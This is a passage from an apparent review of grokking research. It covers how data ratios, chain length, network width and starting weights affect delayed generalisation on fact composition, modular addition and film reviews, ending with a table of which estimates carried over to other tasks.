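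However, the ratio is closely related to the training fraction. Each stated fact can begin about 19 of the combinations used for training and testing, so the network sees 38% of them at a ratio of 7.2 and 95% at a ratio of 18. The time unit also matters. Wang and colleagues compared passes through the data using a fixed batch size, so doubling the data doubles the number of steps in each pass. Someone forecasting steps still needs to know the size of the training set.

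The result is consistent with the theory of competing solutions, as Wang and colleagues argue. Suppose there are A stated facts and the ratio is φ. Memorising everything means storing (1 + φ)A items. The general solution stores at most 2A, because it needs one copy of the facts for the first step and another for the second. Adding people increases both totals in proportion, so A cancels out. In modular addition at a fixed modulus, by contrast, extra pairs increase only the number of items that memorising must store. By this count, the two solutions need equal storage at φ = 1, although the number of stored items is only a rough substitute for weight norm.

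In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tested the idea on facts from Wikipedia. They attribute a minimum ratio of 3.6 to Wang and colleagues, but that is only the lowest ratio in one of the earlier paper's experiments. On questions that compare two places, raising the ratio from 0.5 to 8 increased accuracy on new combinations from 59% to 96%. The number of training items also grew from 180 to 9,000, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the ratio from that of the amount of data. On questions that chain facts together, accuracy was only 7% at a ratio of 6.25.

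A high ratio doesn't help with facts that never appear in a combination during training. Wang and colleagues' network still could not combine such facts after two million training steps. It looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. The upper layers had learned only the facts that came second in a combination during training, so more training can't replace the missing examples.

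Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, solved this problem in a smaller version of the task by repeating each fact with a placeholder in front, so that the fact sat where the second step normally sits. After a delay, the network generalised to facts it had never seen in combinations. It did not generalise when only the uncombined facts had the new format, so the format had to link them to facts the network already knew how to combine. None of the counting arguments for modular addition covers how the examples are arranged.

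Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how the amount of data needed grows with the length of the reasoning chain. They trained for 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for the largest task, and counted 80% accuracy on new questions as success. The smaller set of facts had 10 types of relation and the larger had 20.

| Task | Possible questions | Largest training set that failed | Smallest training set that worked |
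|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, smaller set | 5,000 | None tested | 4,000 (80%) |
| Three steps, smaller set | 50,000 | 8,000 (16%) | 20,000 (40%) |
| Four steps, smaller set | 500,000 | 40,000 (8%) | 80,000 (16%) |
| Two steps, larger set | 40,000 | None tested | 20,000 (50%) |
| Three steps, larger set | 800,000 | 100,000 (12.5%) | 200,000 (25%) |
| Four steps, larger set | 16 million | 1 million (6%) | 2 million (12.5%) |

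Longer chains need more examples but a smaller share of the possible ones. The same is true of larger moduli in the runs at 53, 113 and 401. The number of possible combinations seems to matter more than the number of steps. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two steps, the four-step task needed no more data than the two-step task.

The larger set contains 8,000 stated facts, so the successful runs had 2.5, 25 and 250 questions per fact on the two-, three- and four-step tasks. A ratio that works for one chain length doesn't work for the next. Extra data also shortened training. On the larger three-step task, a network trained on 400,000 questions had reached 100% by training step 5,000, when one trained on half as many was at 10%.

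### Do larger networks need more data?

On the film reviews, larger networks needed more data. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* varied the width from 16 to 256 and used between 10% and 100% of the reviews. The share needed to reach 80% accuracy rose with width, and adding layers had a similar effect. On modular addition, however, Huang and colleagues found that wider networks generalised from fewer pairs.

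Part of the disagreement may come from the definition. Huang and colleagues looked for nearly perfect accuracy on a task where accuracy rises steeply with data. Accuracy on reviews rises slowly, so a slightly less accurate network can appear to need far more data. On Yelp, cutting the data tenfold lowered accuracy by about five points. At that rate, a network one point less accurate needs almost 60% more data to reach the same level.

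The tasks also differ. Addition has one exact rule, while reviews contain many word patterns that hold only some of the time. A larger network may fit more of the accidental patterns, but the width experiment doesn't test this.

The enlarged starting weights are probably more important. Both the film-review and magnet experiments used them, and in Hutchison and Yevick's networks the delay grew with both depth and width. Those networks have five weight matrices and no bias terms in their hidden units, so multiplying every weight by seven multiplies the output scores by 7⁵, or nearly 17,000. Each additional layer multiplies the scores by another seven, which training then has to undo. If large networks trained on the reviews were similarly slow, they would be further from finished when training stopped and would seem to need more data. The comparison is loose, because the film-review transformer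 has normalisation layers that absorb some of the scaling. Repeating the width experiment with ordinary starting weights would show whether the enlarged weights are the cause.

Wang and colleagues did not enlarge the starting weights, and their larger networks generalised in fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same. On sparse parity, increasing the width sped up training only up to a certain point, though it made very slow runs rarer.

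### Language-model pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn from a huge body of general text and usually see most of it only once or a few times. Wang and colleagues' network needed more than 1,100 passes through its data to generalise at a ratio of 7.2. When every batch is new, the training loss already measures performance on unseen text, so the text as a whole shows no gap between memorising and generalising. Generalising could still lag behind memorising for particular facts that the text repeats often. A sudden gain during pretraining is not in itself evidence of grokking, because a skill could also appear suddenly without any memorising beforehand, as in sparse parity.

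*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* conjectures that large models go through the same transition, but too quickly to notice, because they have so much data and several forms of regularisation. Its evidence comes from small transformers with enlarged weights. None of the experiments above followed a language model through pretraining on general text, so they can't be used to estimate a delay or a threshold for that setting. A direct test would be to insert made-up facts into the training text at known rates and track how well the model answers questions that combine them.

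### Which estimates transferred

Outside modular arithmetic, the general relationships have held up better than the numbers.

| Estimate | Form | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| More data shortens the delay | Held for chains of facts and sparse parity, but levelled off on film reviews | No common rate |
| Larger tables need a smaller share of examples | Held for chains of facts | Different shares for each task |
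| Information sets a minimum number of examples | Held | Thousands of times too low for gradient descent on sparse parity |
| Memorising becomes costlier than generalising | Held for chains of facts, as a ratio | No measured crossing point |
| Delay depends on weight decay and starting norm | Direction held for film reviews and magnets | Within a factor of 1.5 on film reviews, 450 times too long on magnets |
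| Wider networks need less data | Reversed on film reviews | None |
| A fixed number or percentage of examples as the threshold | Did not transfer | Differed even between similar networks at modulus 113 |
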